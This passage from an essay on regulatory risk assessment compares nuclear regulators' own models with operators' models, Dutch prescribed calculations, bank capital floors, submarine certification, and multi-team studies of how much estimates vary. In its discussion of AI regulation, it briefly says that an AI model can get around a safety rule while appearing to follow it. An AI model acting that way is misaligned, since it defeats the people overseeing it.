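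The way he chose the findings makes the gap look more one-sided than it is. A finding normally becomes yellow or red because the NRC's estimate is high, so cases in which the NRC's figure was lower than the owner's would tend to drop out. If two models were each equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, neither would be higher on average across all findings. But among the findings where the NRC's model came out high, its result would be either equal to the owner's or nine times as large. This selection can't create a gap between models that give the same results, though, so ratios of 40 or 100 mean that the models' results differed widely to begin with. Owners also had a reason to argue for low figures, because a lower figure could mean a milder rating.

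The ratios also compare something narrower than the table might suggest. When Lochbaum republished the comparison in September 2015, he specified that the figures were how much the deficiency increased the frequency of core damage. Two models can give very different increases but similar total frequencies. If the normal rate is 0.00002 a year in both, and the owner estimates that a fault raised it to 0.000021 while the regulator estimates 0.00003, the increases differ tenfold but the totals differ by less than half.

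The Browns Ferry valve is the most instructive case because it appears twice. The labels "high" and "low" suggest that one side gave a range. The ratio is 4.4 at one end and 100 at the other, a factor of 23 within a single finding. This fits the NRC staff's explanation that assumptions about the event matter more than the model. Three of the four largest ratios involve flooding, perhaps partly because few SPAR models covered external hazards at the time.

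Lochbaum is right that nobody should take a colour directly from either model when the two are this far apart. But his radar-gun comparison doesn't justify abandoning the models. The two estimates for Watts Bar differed by a factor of 779, so at least one side was badly wrong about flooding, and a single estimate would not have revealed that. The regulator still has to find out which assumption produced the gap, because the two results alone don't identify it.

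### What a second model costs

In 2016, an NRC steering committee worried about the annual cost of SPAR had staff compare three options: keep SPAR, run the owners' models, or accept the owners' results. The committee stopped work on the third option because it would compromise the agency's independence, even though the industry preferred it and it would probably have been the cheapest.

NRC staff estimated that switching to the plant owners' models would cost between $6.5 million and $16.9 million in the 2019 fiscal year, compared with $5.4 million for maintaining SPAR. By 2025, using the owners' models would cost between $4.9 million and $6.6 million, compared with $4.5 million for SPAR. The agency would have had to buy software, hire and train staff, and work with more than 70 models that lacked common conventions. It would also have lost the ability to analyse many plants quickly when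 the same problem might affect all of them.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General criticised how the staff had reached these figures. The staff never finished the analysis, and some did not know that another NRC office had already produced its own estimate. That other office put SPAR at $3.0 million a year and the owners' models at $3.2 million, after a $7.9 million transition. The two offices' figures differed, but both offices found that switching would save nothing. Independence therefore costs little extra, at least for a regulator that already has a set of models. A regulator starting from scratch would also have to pay to build them.

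A reviewer's own models can also fall out of date. The NRC's goal was to make significant updates to 10 to 12 models a year, so each of its 75 SPAR models would get one every six to eight years. In fiscal year 2015 it updated only six, for lack of resources. It also made smaller changes to about 30 models for particular analyses and was updating the failure data in all 75. Even so, a plant can install a new generator long before its SPAR model includes it.

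The NRC also depends on owners for much of what it knows about their plants. Owners voluntarily submit their PRA results for the comparison with SPAR. For a separate and more ambitious study, which follows accidents through to their effects on the public, the NRC used information that one plant's owner had voluntarily provided about the plant as it was in 2012. A regulator with its own model therefore still has to secure access to data. Owners worry that the NRC could not fully protect their commercial secrets, though NRC managers pointed out that the agency regularly handles such material.

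### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, recommended that the NRC stop using SPAR to rate findings and use the owners' PRAs instead. It argued that the owners' PRAs model the plants more accurately, while SPAR models are deliberately simplified, updated less often and sometimes behind on design changes. The NRC's own figures give some support to the criticism of the update schedule. But the recommendation doesn't specify whether the NRC would run the owners' models or simply accept their results. The NRC had rejected the second option in 2016 as incompatible with its role.

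On 25 March 2026 the Commission approved the largest changes to its oversight of reactors since 2000. Together with earlier and related changes, they cut baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis's detailed account, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), mentions no change that removes SPAR from the rating of findings. However, inspectors will record fewer findings, and some ratings will have lesser consequences. For example, a white finding that the owner identified itself no longer counts towards closer oversight, though inspectors still follow it up.

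The NRC's own models helped support the argument for inspecting less. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff pointed out that the yearly number of accident precursors, meaning events or equipment faults that could have contributed to a serious accident, had fallen by about 60 per cent in 25 years. The NRC analyses precursors with SPAR and applies fairly consistent criteria to all plants, so it can follow such a trend across the industry. This would be difficult with a separate model from each owner.

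SPAR's role could still change with little public notice. The Commission has decided that future revisions to the oversight process are generally not policy matters, so the staff will inform the commissioners of revisions instead of asking for approval, unless a majority decides that a planned revision does raise a policy matter. Morgan Lewis points out that the agency does not always publish the notes that inform them. Separately, the NRC has proposed letting owners use quantitative risk results to show that a change to a plant causes no more than a minimal increase in accident frequency. More would then depend on the owners' numbers, so an independent check would be more valuable.

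The check also needs people who can question the result. At a congressional hearing in May, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell said that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced staff and would replace them with interns and fellows. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports his remarks, along with a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. An inexperienced analyst can run SPAR but would find it harder to judge whether operators would have started a pump by hand.

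### When a consultant may use its own model

A consultant may use its own model if the client has agreed to it, understands it and remains responsible for the decision. These conditions apply whether the client is a regulator or an operator, but their consequences differ.

A regulator can hire a consultant to build the independent model. Idaho National Laboratory develops and maintains SPAR under agreements with the NRC, whose staff manage the work. Under the NRC's handbook, the developer or an experienced specialist should make all but the simplest modifications, but the agency's analyst is responsible for ensuring that the model matches the plant closely enough for the event in question. The British regulator uses contractors in a similar way on a smaller scale. The contractor that checked some of the UK ABWR's accident scenarios supplied evidence for the inspector but had no authority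 of its own.

An operator's consultant has more freedom over method, because the British rules don't prescribe one. But the operator still has to be an intelligent customer, and it can't be one if the consultant won't disclose how its software works, however good the software is. A consultant also can't use its own model where the rules prescribe a particular model.

The SPAR manuals are a good guide to what a consultant should document. They record the reasons for including each initiating event, the assumptions in the event trees and fault trees, and the conditions under which each safety system counts as successful. They give the sources of the failure data and explain how the model handles common causes, human error and dependence between human actions. They also contain baseline results, so that another analyst can rerun the model and compare the results. A consultant should also state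 which information came from the operator and explain every large difference from the operator's result.

For AI, that explanation may be more useful than the consultant's number. Outside assessors such as the non-profit METR have begun to write their own risk assessments of AI developers, but they have few failure records to draw on. If a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and a consultant puts it at 1 in 500, a regulator can't tell from the two figures whether the developer missed a scenario or the consultant just asked more pessimistic experts.

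## The view that fixed rules should limit what any risk model decides

A regulator with two risk estimates that differ by a factor of 40 still has to make a decision. Some people don't want the outcome to depend on which modeller argues better, so they would write part of the decision into rules beforehand. The rules could tell every company how to calculate its risk, or cap what a company can gain by calculating it differently. They could also require a system to be certified on physical evidence, without probability estimates. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) distinguishes prescriptive regulations, which specify the methods an applicant must use, from deterministic regulations, which assess safety without considering how probable an event is.

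### One calculation for every Dutch chemical site

Dutch law prohibits houses and schools where an unprotected person would have more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying in an accident at a nearby site that handles dangerous substances. This limit appears on a map as a line around the site, and moving it a few metres can decide whether someone may build on a particular plot.

Consultants used to draw the line with whatever software they preferred, and a benchmark study in 2001 found that their results differed significantly. Van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues (2013) explain in *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning* that the legislature thought whether a site met a legal limit shouldn't depend so heavily on the choice of model or on expert judgement. So the government chose a single program, SAFETI-NL, in 2006 and made it compulsory by law in 2008. Its manual fixes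 the accident scenarios, the failure frequencies and most of the other inputs. For a storage tank, the analyst models only three accidents: the whole contents escape at once, the tank empties in ten minutes, or it leaks through a 10-millimetre hole.

RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, manages the method, and its own staff reviewed the first five years. *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* (Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues, 2013) found that calculations had become much more uniform and that companies and local authorities argued less. Authorities had the same software as the companies and received the input files with each report, so they could rerun the calculation. They sometimes found that the figures in a report didn't match those in the files, often because someone had copied them wrongly. This kind of audit is quick because the reviewer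 has to check only the inputs, not the model.

The rules do allow a company or its consultant to use another model, on four conditions. The difference has to matter for the planning decision, validation has to show that the alternative is better for the specific case, the model has to be well documented with reproducible results, and it has to be available to other users, so that no company gains an advantage from a private model. In five years RIVM recorded only two requests. It rejected one immediately for lack of information. The other was to use a different model of burning gas jets for a natural gas plant, which predicted shorter flames and therefore a smaller restricted area. After an extensive investigation, RIVM's experts concluded that the model was acceptable if the applicant made it available to others.

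Standard software also attracted people who knew little about risk analysis. By 2010 about 190 organisations had a licence, which required one employee to take a four-day course. The Netherlands needed only about 250 calculations a year, so most users had little practice, and the quality of their work varied widely. In Flanders, where the authorities recognised individual experts instead, 23 people in 12 companies did this work. A prescribed model reduces disagreement between experts, but someone still has to decide how to represent a complicated plant in it. Some users skipped this step and left the default values in place, ignoring, for example, the gas that would flow out of connecting pipes.

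### When the common number is wrong

If every company must use the same failure rate, a mistake in that rate affects every site. Van Xanten and colleagues investigated this for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas. The safety distance at these stations is based on the explosion of a road tanker, in which the tank bursts and its contents boil into vapour and usually catch fire.

It took an extensive search to trace the official probability to three studies from 1969, 1974 and 1975, which mainly concerned steam vessels. A Dutch study published in 1982 then reduced the failure rate by a factor of at least ten without a thorough argument, and the reduction was still in the compulsory manual decades later. The resulting explosion probability was between 0.00000007 and 0.00000025 a year. British regulators used 0.00001 for stationary tanks, roughly 40 to 140 times higher. The Dutch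 rules therefore made one answer to an open technical question legally binding, although the difference doesn't prove that the British figure is right.

The size of the restricted area depends heavily on this number. For a station that sells 1,000 cubic metres of gas a year and receives it from tankers without heat insulation, van Xanten and colleagues calculated these distances:

| Chance of an explosion while a tanker unloads | Distance from the filling point to the one-in-a-million line |
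|---|---|
| As prescribed | 50 m |
| 50% higher | 100 m |
| Ten times higher | 190 m |

Some of the other assumptions are pessimistic. The Dutch formula for deaths from heat puts the 50 per cent fatality line 200 metres from a large tanker fire, compared with 130 metres under the British formula and 70 metres under a third. These errors may partly cancel out, but a local authority that sees only the official line cannot tell whether they do.

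Correcting a mistake is also harder once it is in the law. The manual made the chance of immediate ignition depend on how much gas escapes, although it depends on what caused the burst. The stated reason was to stay as consistent as possible with earlier calculations. Uijt de Haag and colleagues acknowledged that every update requires a change in legislation and a survey of its effects on land use, and that the financial consequences may prevent new knowledge from being adopted. RIVM later worked with other parties on a *Framework for the adjustment of the quantitative risk assessment methodology*, which sets out the steps for changing the method. Despite these criticisms, the calculation is still prescribed, and RIVM still lists SAFETI-NL as the model for facilities.

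I think the more serious problem for safety is that the Dutch method gives companies little credit for improvements. Its fixed failure rates are based on the assumption that standard precautions are present, whether or not they are, and aren't adjusted for better training or management. In the imaginary plant with two safeguards, the official risk is 0.0002 accidents a year under the rule that nobody may claim better than 1 in 5 for the second safeguard. If the operator moves safeguard B to a separate power supply, the real risk falls from 0.0005 to 0.00005, but the official figure stays at 0.0002, so an operator that cared only about that figure would have no reason to make the change.

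Van Xanten and colleagues wanted decision-makers to see more than the two official risk measures, including information about which precautions would make a site safer. They did not conclude that regulators should give up quantitative risk analysis.

### A floor under a bank's own model

Bank regulators have tried a compromise in which banks keep their own risk models, but there is a limit to how much those models can lower a bank's required capital. Capital is money from shareholders and similar sources that can absorb losses. Under the Basel output floor, a requirement calculated with a bank's own model can't be less than 72.5 per cent of what the standard formula gives.

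Suppose the standard formula requires €10 billion and the bank's own model gives €6 billion. The floor is €7.25 billion, so the bank needs that much. If its model had given €8 billion, it would need €8 billion, because the floor only matters when the model's result is lower. However low the model's result is, the bank saves at most €2.75 billion. Supporters of a floor point out that banks' models can give different results for the same loans, so some of the savings may come from the model rather than from safer lending.

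The floor makes a dishonest or mistaken model less profitable, but it can also remove the reward for a good one. If the bank in the example reduced its real risk until an accurate model gave €5 billion, it would still need €7.25 billion unless the standard formula also reflected the reduction.

Where the law sets a single pass mark, a floor can make the operator's own estimate irrelevant. At the imaginary plant, 72.5 per cent of the prescribed figure of 0.0002 is 0.000145 accidents a year, which is over the limit of 0.0001. The plant fails even though the operator estimates 0.00005, so the floor has the same effect as replacing the operator's model with the prescribed one. Refusing the plant is right if the safeguards share a power supply, although the figure of 0.000145 is still more than three times too low. If they don't share one, the regulator refuses a plant that meets the limit.

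### Submarines and evidence that can be checked

People who want to keep probability out of certification object instead that nobody can check even a careful estimate of a rare accident by observation. To confirm a rate of one accident in 20,000 years, an inspector would have to watch the imaginary plant for tens of thousands of years.

Deterministic analysis avoids the problem by testing whether a system survives a particular event, however unlikely. As Touzet and colleagues describe it, analysts choose a limited set of severe but credible accidents, make pessimistic assumptions and check the result against fixed criteria. For example, an aircraft manufacturer must show that its aircraft can still climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, even if engines rarely fail.

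The US Navy takes this furthest in SUBSAFE, its safety programme for submarines. The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963, and *Effects of the USS Thresher Disaster upon Submarine Safety and Deep-Submergence Capabilities* (Callaghan, 1987) describes the loss as a catalyst for improvements in submarine design, construction and operation. Investigators found that the system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks had failed, pipe joints were poorly bonded, ultrasonic inspections were inadequate, and vital equipment was hard to reach in an emergency.

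SUBSAFE covers the structures, systems and components that keep a submarine's hull watertight or allow it to recover from flooding. The Navy separates responsibility for the design, the materials, and the construction and testing, so that each can be checked independently. Certification requires "objective quality evidence", which means statements about quality based on observations, measurements or tests that someone can verify, such as evidence of a hull's strength at a given pressure or a record of which material a supplier delivered. The Navy requires this evidence however good the work was or whoever did it. It doesn't use probabilistic risk assessments for certification because they can't be verified in this way.

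SUBSAFE engineers still draw fault trees and event trees to work out how a disaster might happen, but they look for evidence that the submarine can withstand each scenario instead of estimating its probability. At the imaginary plant, an inspector using this approach would refuse certification until the operator proved that A and B have separate power supplies. The inspector would not need to argue about whether 0.01 × 0.05 is justified.

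In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a reply to a well-known critic of safety cases, Wilkinson considers submarines a poor comparison with offshore oil and gas. One organisation runs a fairly uniform fleet of submarines, while many companies operate drilling rigs, fixed platforms and floating production vessels with different risks. Rule-makers can write detailed rules for a few classes of submarine, but he thinks they could never have kept up with offshore technology.

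The Navy does use probabilities outside certification. When it has no evidence from experience, as with fires in new lithium-ion batteries, analysts may estimate the chance of an accident and use that estimate to help improve the design. Certification still depends on gathering objective quality evidence.

### Leveson and confirmation bias

Wilkinson was answering Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is and overlook other evidence, often without noticing. She recommended that they try to show it is unsafe instead.

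The Nimrod aircraft's safety case fits this description. Haddon-Cave found it full of errors and thought it had missed the key dangers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his reminder that safety cases are about "managing risk, not assuming safety" and identifies the same problems in Leveson's criticisms.

Her argument also applies to auditors. If a company gives a regulator a well-organised argument for safety, the regulator may adopt the company's way of thinking. This resembles the worry that an auditor inherits the operator's omissions, but here even a complete set of scenarios wouldn't solve the problem, because the regulator would already have accepted the company's view of those scenarios.

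Wilkinson agreed that the bias matters but thought Leveson had paid too little attention to the remedy, a capable regulator that challenges the case rigorously. He also pointed out that prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, since they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe. He found no support for her claim that offshore oil and some other industries had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases. He was defending his own work, having helped develop the British and Australian offshore regimes, but he was right to ask for a source because she gave none.

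Other specialists accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject objections that rest on false premises, such as the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research indicating that keeping the bias out is extremely difficult or even impossible. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it. One possible answer is that they also apply fixed tests, such as the climb after an engine failure, whose results a persuasive argument can't change.

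This view does not require a ban on probabilities. A team could follow Leveson's advice and use a PRA to look for ways a plant might fail. Software is a better reason to leave the numbers out. A program can do exactly what its specification requires and still cause an accident because the specification was wrong. No component has failed, so the modeller has no failure rate to enter. Software also connects parts of a system that would otherwise be independent, which makes it less sound to multiply their failure rates.

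### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The American nuclear regulator has backed away from a risk estimate in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, was the first large attempt to calculate the risk of nuclear accidents with event trees and fault trees. It estimated the chance of a complete core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and concluded that nuclear power added very little to the risks people already faced.

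Critics attacked the study's numbers and how it presented them. A panel organised by the American Physical Society objected, for example, that the fatality estimates counted only deaths in the first 24 hours and so left out later cancers. The NRC then appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978 that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities. In January 1979 the NRC accepted many of the criticisms and withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary.

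Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A small leak of cooling water, several equipment failures and operator mistakes combined to cause the accident. Such combinations had been hard to predict with deterministic analysis because it focused on a few severe accidents, such as the sudden break of a large pipe. The Reactor Safety Study had rated small leaks as more likely than large ones and had included human error. The NRC changed its mind about the study's method, and in the 1990s all American nuclear plants submitted PRAs.

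Defenders of PRA see this as the best evidence that fixed rules aren't enough. A designer can meet every requirement for individual accidents and still miss a combination of failures that nobody thought to include. The imaginary plant would satisfy a rule requiring two working safeguards even if a single power cut could disable both.

But the Lewis group's criticism still stands, because it concerned how certain the numbers were. Three Mile Island was a single accident, so it provides little evidence about whether meltdowns happen once in 20,000 reactor-years or once in 5,000. It mainly supports using a risk model to find which accidents deserve attention. The model needed probabilities for that too, since it had to rank small leaks above large ones, but a ranking can still be right despite errors that would make a comparison with a legal limit worthless.

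A mistake in a fixed rule can also carry over into a risk model. The Reactor Safety Study treated tsunamis and hurricane waves as negligible because designers had to plan for the largest waves they could expect. In 2011 a tsunami larger than the designers had planned for disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. A deterministic test that used the same wave height would have given no warning either.

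Regulators usually combine fixed rules with risk models. Touzet and colleagues studied nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five use both deterministic and probabilistic methods, in different proportions. Wilkinson makes the same point about offshore oil. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha platform disaster, recommended both prescriptive rules and safety cases, and Britain adopted both.

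### Can anyone give such guarantees for AI?

Touzet and colleagues want AI regulation to follow this pattern. They argue that some possible harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to provide deterministic proof of safety against them. The other industries don't meet that standard. The take-off test shows that an aircraft can climb after losing one engine, but it doesn't reduce the chance of a crash to zero. A more modest version would require proof that an AI system withstands specified events, however unlikely.

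Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that even this is out of reach for present AI systems. An engineer can test a pump separately and use physics to predict how it will behave in a reactor. An AI model has no comparable parts, because developers adjust billions of numerical values to fit data and have no blueprint of the logic that results. General-purpose AI models also have so many uses, and gain new capabilities so unexpectedly, that nobody can draw up a complete and stable list of accidents to test against. Even a well-defined safety boundary may not hold, since an AI model can get around a rule while appearing to follow it. Nobody can safely stage a real loss of control to see what happens, or say with confidence which measurements would warn of one.

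They propose more research into AI systems that can be proven safe, and into interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. That may be the right long-term aim, but it gives a regulator nothing to apply to the next system a developer wants to release.

A prescribed risk model would be easier to introduce. Touzet and colleagues describe one proposal that multiplies the chances that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it and that harm follows. A regulator could require every developer to use this formula and could fix some of the values. The Dutch experience is a reason for caution, because a poorly supported number stayed in the rules for decades even though engineers had far more data on pressure vessels than anyone has on AI misuse. Uijt de Haag and colleagues also found that the prescribed method doesn't always cover new technologies adequately. They recommend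 first checking whether the substances, processes or scale of operation are new, and adapting the method if they are. Under an equivalent test for advanced AI, almost every major release would count as new.

SUBSAFE-style rules could still cover the equipment and procedures around an AI model. An inspector can check whether a test computer has an internet connection, even if nobody can prove what the AI model would do with one.

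## How much the result depends on who builds the model

A risk estimate depends on who built the model as well as on the plant. If competent teams modelling the same plant reach very different estimates, an auditor can confirm that one team worked carefully but can't certify its estimate. In that case, an independent model gives the regulator a second estimate that may be no better than the first. The gaps between the SPAR models and the owners' PRAs don't show how much depends on the modeller, because the two sides had different interests and sometimes different information. Researchers have run cleaner tests by having several teams model the same plant, which none of them owned.

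### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Between 1998 and 2001, the European Commission funded ASSURANCE, a project in which seven teams from consultancies, research institutes, a university and the British safety regulator analysed the same ammonia store. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares their results. The store had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank and ten smaller pressurised tanks, and it received ammonia by ship, truck and pipeline. The teams had the same documents, one site visit and a shared list of questions and answers.

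Each team drew up its own list of possible accidents and calculated the risk. All the teams also assessed 11 accidents from a common list. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen. The seventh instead counted how many independent faults it would take to cause each accident.

The lists differed a good deal in detail, but every team found the most important accidents. Their frequency estimates differed much more. For a truck breaking away from its unloading arm, or the arm rupturing, estimates ranged from once in 270 years to once in 6.7 million years.

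Some of the disagreement came from confusion about the plant. For a leak in the feed pipe, one team counted 10 metres of pipe and another counted 1,000. One team assumed another pipe was used for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was used all year. Teams also took different failure rates from the same database. The organisers therefore fixed the pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and the six teams recalculated their frequencies. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest, before and after the recalculation.

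| Accident | Teams' own inputs | Common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Break in a 10-inch discharge pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break in a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Major leak from the feed pipe | 42 | 26 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Failure at the ship's unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Failure at the truck's unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

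For the discharge pipe, nearly all the disagreement disappeared. The teams had unknowingly disagreed about facts that someone at the plant could have looked up.

The truck's unloading arm is a harder case. One team split the accident into four causes: a mechanical break, a truck that moves off by accident, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. It found general failure data only for the mechanical break, so it guessed the other three, and the guesses dominated its final estimate, which was 350 times the next highest. Lauridsen and colleagues called the estimate exceptionally pessimistic and pointed out that the spread would shrink to normal without it. They may be right, but drivers do sometimes pull away with the hose attached. A team that includes such an accident with a poor number may understand the plant better than five teams that rely on a database entry for broken arms,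 so a regulator can't assume that the estimate most teams agree on is the right one.

Using common inputs widened the disagreement about the truck's tank, because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as one or two orders of magnitude (a factor of 10 to 100) for everything except the truck's unloading arm, but their own figures for the truck's tank and the ship's arm are well outside that range.

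The teams also disagreed about the harm an accident would do. If a ship's tank ruptured and spilled ammonia on the water, one team expected a concentration that kills 1 per cent of people to reach 65 metres, while two others expected it to reach 10 kilometres. Their assumptions about how much of the ammonia would evaporate ranged from 8 to 60 per cent. The teams also meant different things by "catastrophic rupture" of the large refrigerated tank. Some assumed that the whole contents would escape at once, some that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one that only part of the roof would fail.

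### Rankings and decisions

The six teams that estimated frequencies agreed better on the accidents' order of likelihood. All six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as least likely, and four ranked the failure at the ship's unloading arm as most likely. After the recalculation, all six ranked the ship's arm first, but two no longer ranked the truck's tank last.

The result also depended on the method. The team that counted faults ranked the truck's tank among the most likely accidents, because one or two faults could cause it, and the ship's arm among the least likely, because that accident needed more than three. This reversed the order, because the team counted safeguards without considering how good they were.

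For planning decisions, the differences between teams mattered less in some places than the spread in their frequencies would imply. Five teams drew comparable lines around the site to mark where a person's yearly risk of death falls to one in a million, the limit in Dutch law. The average distance of that line from the plant ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, a factor of two. A distance tends to change less than the frequency behind it, as it did in the Dutch calculation for filling stations. But the average distance to the line for a yearly risk of one in 100,000, which is closer to the ammonia store, ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. A house 500 metres away would therefore be inside that line for some teams and outside it for others.

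Every team that calculated the risk of multiple deaths still found it too high under the Dutch criterion for existing sites. Under this criterion, an accident expected once in 100,000 years should kill no more than 10 people, and the teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000. The organisers had invented a dense population around the store so that differences between the teams' results would be visible.

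### Predictions compared with real crews

Nobody could say which ammonia team was right, because the accidents are too rare to observe. Estimates of human error are easier to test. PRAs include the chance that staff will fail at a task such as isolating a leak, which analysts estimate using methods known as human reliability analysis.

The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compared estimates of human reliability with what operators did in a nuclear control-room simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how 14 licensed crews would handle two kinds of accident, each in an easy and a difficult version. The crews didn't know the scenarios beforehand, and the staff who analysed their performance hadn't seen the predictions.

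In one accident scenario, a tube ruptured in a steam generator, and the crew had to identify the damaged generator and isolate it. All 14 crews did this in the easy version. In the difficult version, some of the radiation readings also failed, and seven crews didn't complete the task. Analysts should have estimated a high chance of failure there, but some estimates for the hardest tasks were too low. Several analysts correctly described what would confuse the crews but didn't account for it in their estimates.

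The methods gave significantly different probabilities for the same task, even though the organisers had defined each task very strictly. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports that calculated and experimental results were spread over "close to three digits", which presumably means a factor of nearly 1,000.

Rankings were less reliable than in the ammonia exercise. Many analyses ranked the tasks in an order that didn't match how difficult the crews found them, and in some, the probabilities for very easy and very hard tasks differed by less than a factor of ten. This may be because two versions of the same accident are harder to tell apart than a ship's unloading arm and a truck's tank. No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low, so a regulator can't choose one method as a safe upper limit.

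Assumptions about dependence also caused errors, this time by making the risk look too high. The operator of the imaginary plant had made the opposite mistake. In the other accident, the reactor lost its normal feedwater. The crew had to cool it by letting out some of its coolant and pumping in fresh water, preferably before the steam generators boiled dry. Most analysts assumed that a crew that missed this first deadline would probably also miss the second, when the core would be damaged. In fact, every crew that missed the first deadline started the cooling in time to prevent damage. The NRC suggests that new information and changing conditions can help a crew recover, while the usual methods look at fixed features such as whether the same people are following the same procedure.

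With one exception, only one team applied each method at Halden, so it was hard to tell whether the method or the analyst had caused a difference. In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) had several teams apply each of four methods to crews at an American simulator. The teams could also visit the plant and interview its staff, which the Halden teams couldn't. The general findings were similar to Halden's, and teams using the same method differed. They formed different impressions from interviews with the plant's trainers, estimated different times for the same action, and disagreed about when a crew should get credit for correcting its own mistake. A regulator that prescribes a method of human reliability analysis therefore removes only part of the variation.

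### Do separately built models fail separately?

Two risk models can agree because they share a mistake, as at the imaginary plant. Software engineers have tested how often programs share mistakes. If three teams each write a program from the same specification and the computer accepts the answer that at least two programs give, one team's mistake does no harm, but if two teams make the same mistake, the computer accepts their wrong answer.

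Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to pass a test of 200 typical inputs and then ran on a million more.

If two such programs each fail on 100 of the million inputs and their failures are independent, the expected number of inputs on which both fail is 0.01. The programs in the experiment were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. One likely explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody.

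*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that hardware can fail independently when it wears out, but that design mistakes are not necessarily independent. A risk model's errors come from its makers' reasoning and sources, so they are more like design mistakes in software than wear in hardware.

In the ammonia exercise, the organisers fixed the length of the feed pipe at 10 metres and its use at 8,000 hours a year. Three of the six teams then gave the same frequency for a major leak, 0.0000009 a year. Each had taken a general failure rate of about 0.0000001 per metre per year and multiplied it by the pipe's length and the fraction of the year it was in use. If that rate is wrong for this pipe, all three results are wrong by the same factor, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than the rate itself.

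The programming experiment doesn't show how often risk models share an error. Its programmers were students working from one specification, while risk analysts may come from different professions and use different methods. The team that counted faults approached the problem differently from the other six. A tester can also compare a program's output with a correct answer, but nobody knows the correct frequency of ammonia tank ruptures. The finding that every team identified the important accidents comes from comparing the teams with one another, so it wouldn't reveal an accident that they all missed.

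Even for software, the assumption that failures are independent can't be tested at very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't show that programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. A regulator that trusts an estimate of one accident in a million years because a second model agrees similarly assumes, without being able to test it, that the two models' errors are independent.

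Large language models have made it easier to produce many versions of a program, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people experimenting with this. A reviewer could produce ten risk models in the same way, but if one AI model wrote them all, they might well omit the same accident.

### What a reviewer can still establish

The ammonia results are consistent with a second model sometimes correcting the first. When two estimates for a pipe differ because one modeller used 10 metres and the other used 1,000, a reviewer can measure the pipe. An auditor might find the error without a second estimate, but having one makes it clearer where to look. For the truck's unloading arm, the comparison would instead leave the reviewer with three guesses and no data. The reviewer could still report that the result depends on those guesses, which is more useful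 to a regulator than an average of the six estimates.

A reviewer can also support a verdict if the margin is larger than the likely disagreement between teams, as it is for the ammonia store with its invented neighbours. The imaginary plant with two safeguards passes by only a factor of two, which is too little because even the closest estimates in the table differ by a factor of six. The table's ratios come from one chemical site and may not apply to a reactor. But a reviewer who wants to certify a small margin needs some evidence that another competent team would also have found one.

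The operator's own uncertainty range isn't enough to show how much the result depends on who builds the model. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which the ranges that individual teams gave were significantly narrower than the spread of estimates across the teams.

Replacing numbers with categories doesn't solve the problem by itself. Touzet and colleagues give the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which places dangers in bands of likelihood and impact. Bands can help if everyone uses the same ones, but the ammonia teams didn't share an understanding of words such as "likely" or "catastrophic", and several used different definitions from one project to the next. Lauridsen and colleagues therefore want analysts to define accidents precisely. They also want assumptions reported, but admit that reporting every one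 is difficult.

### An experiment for AI

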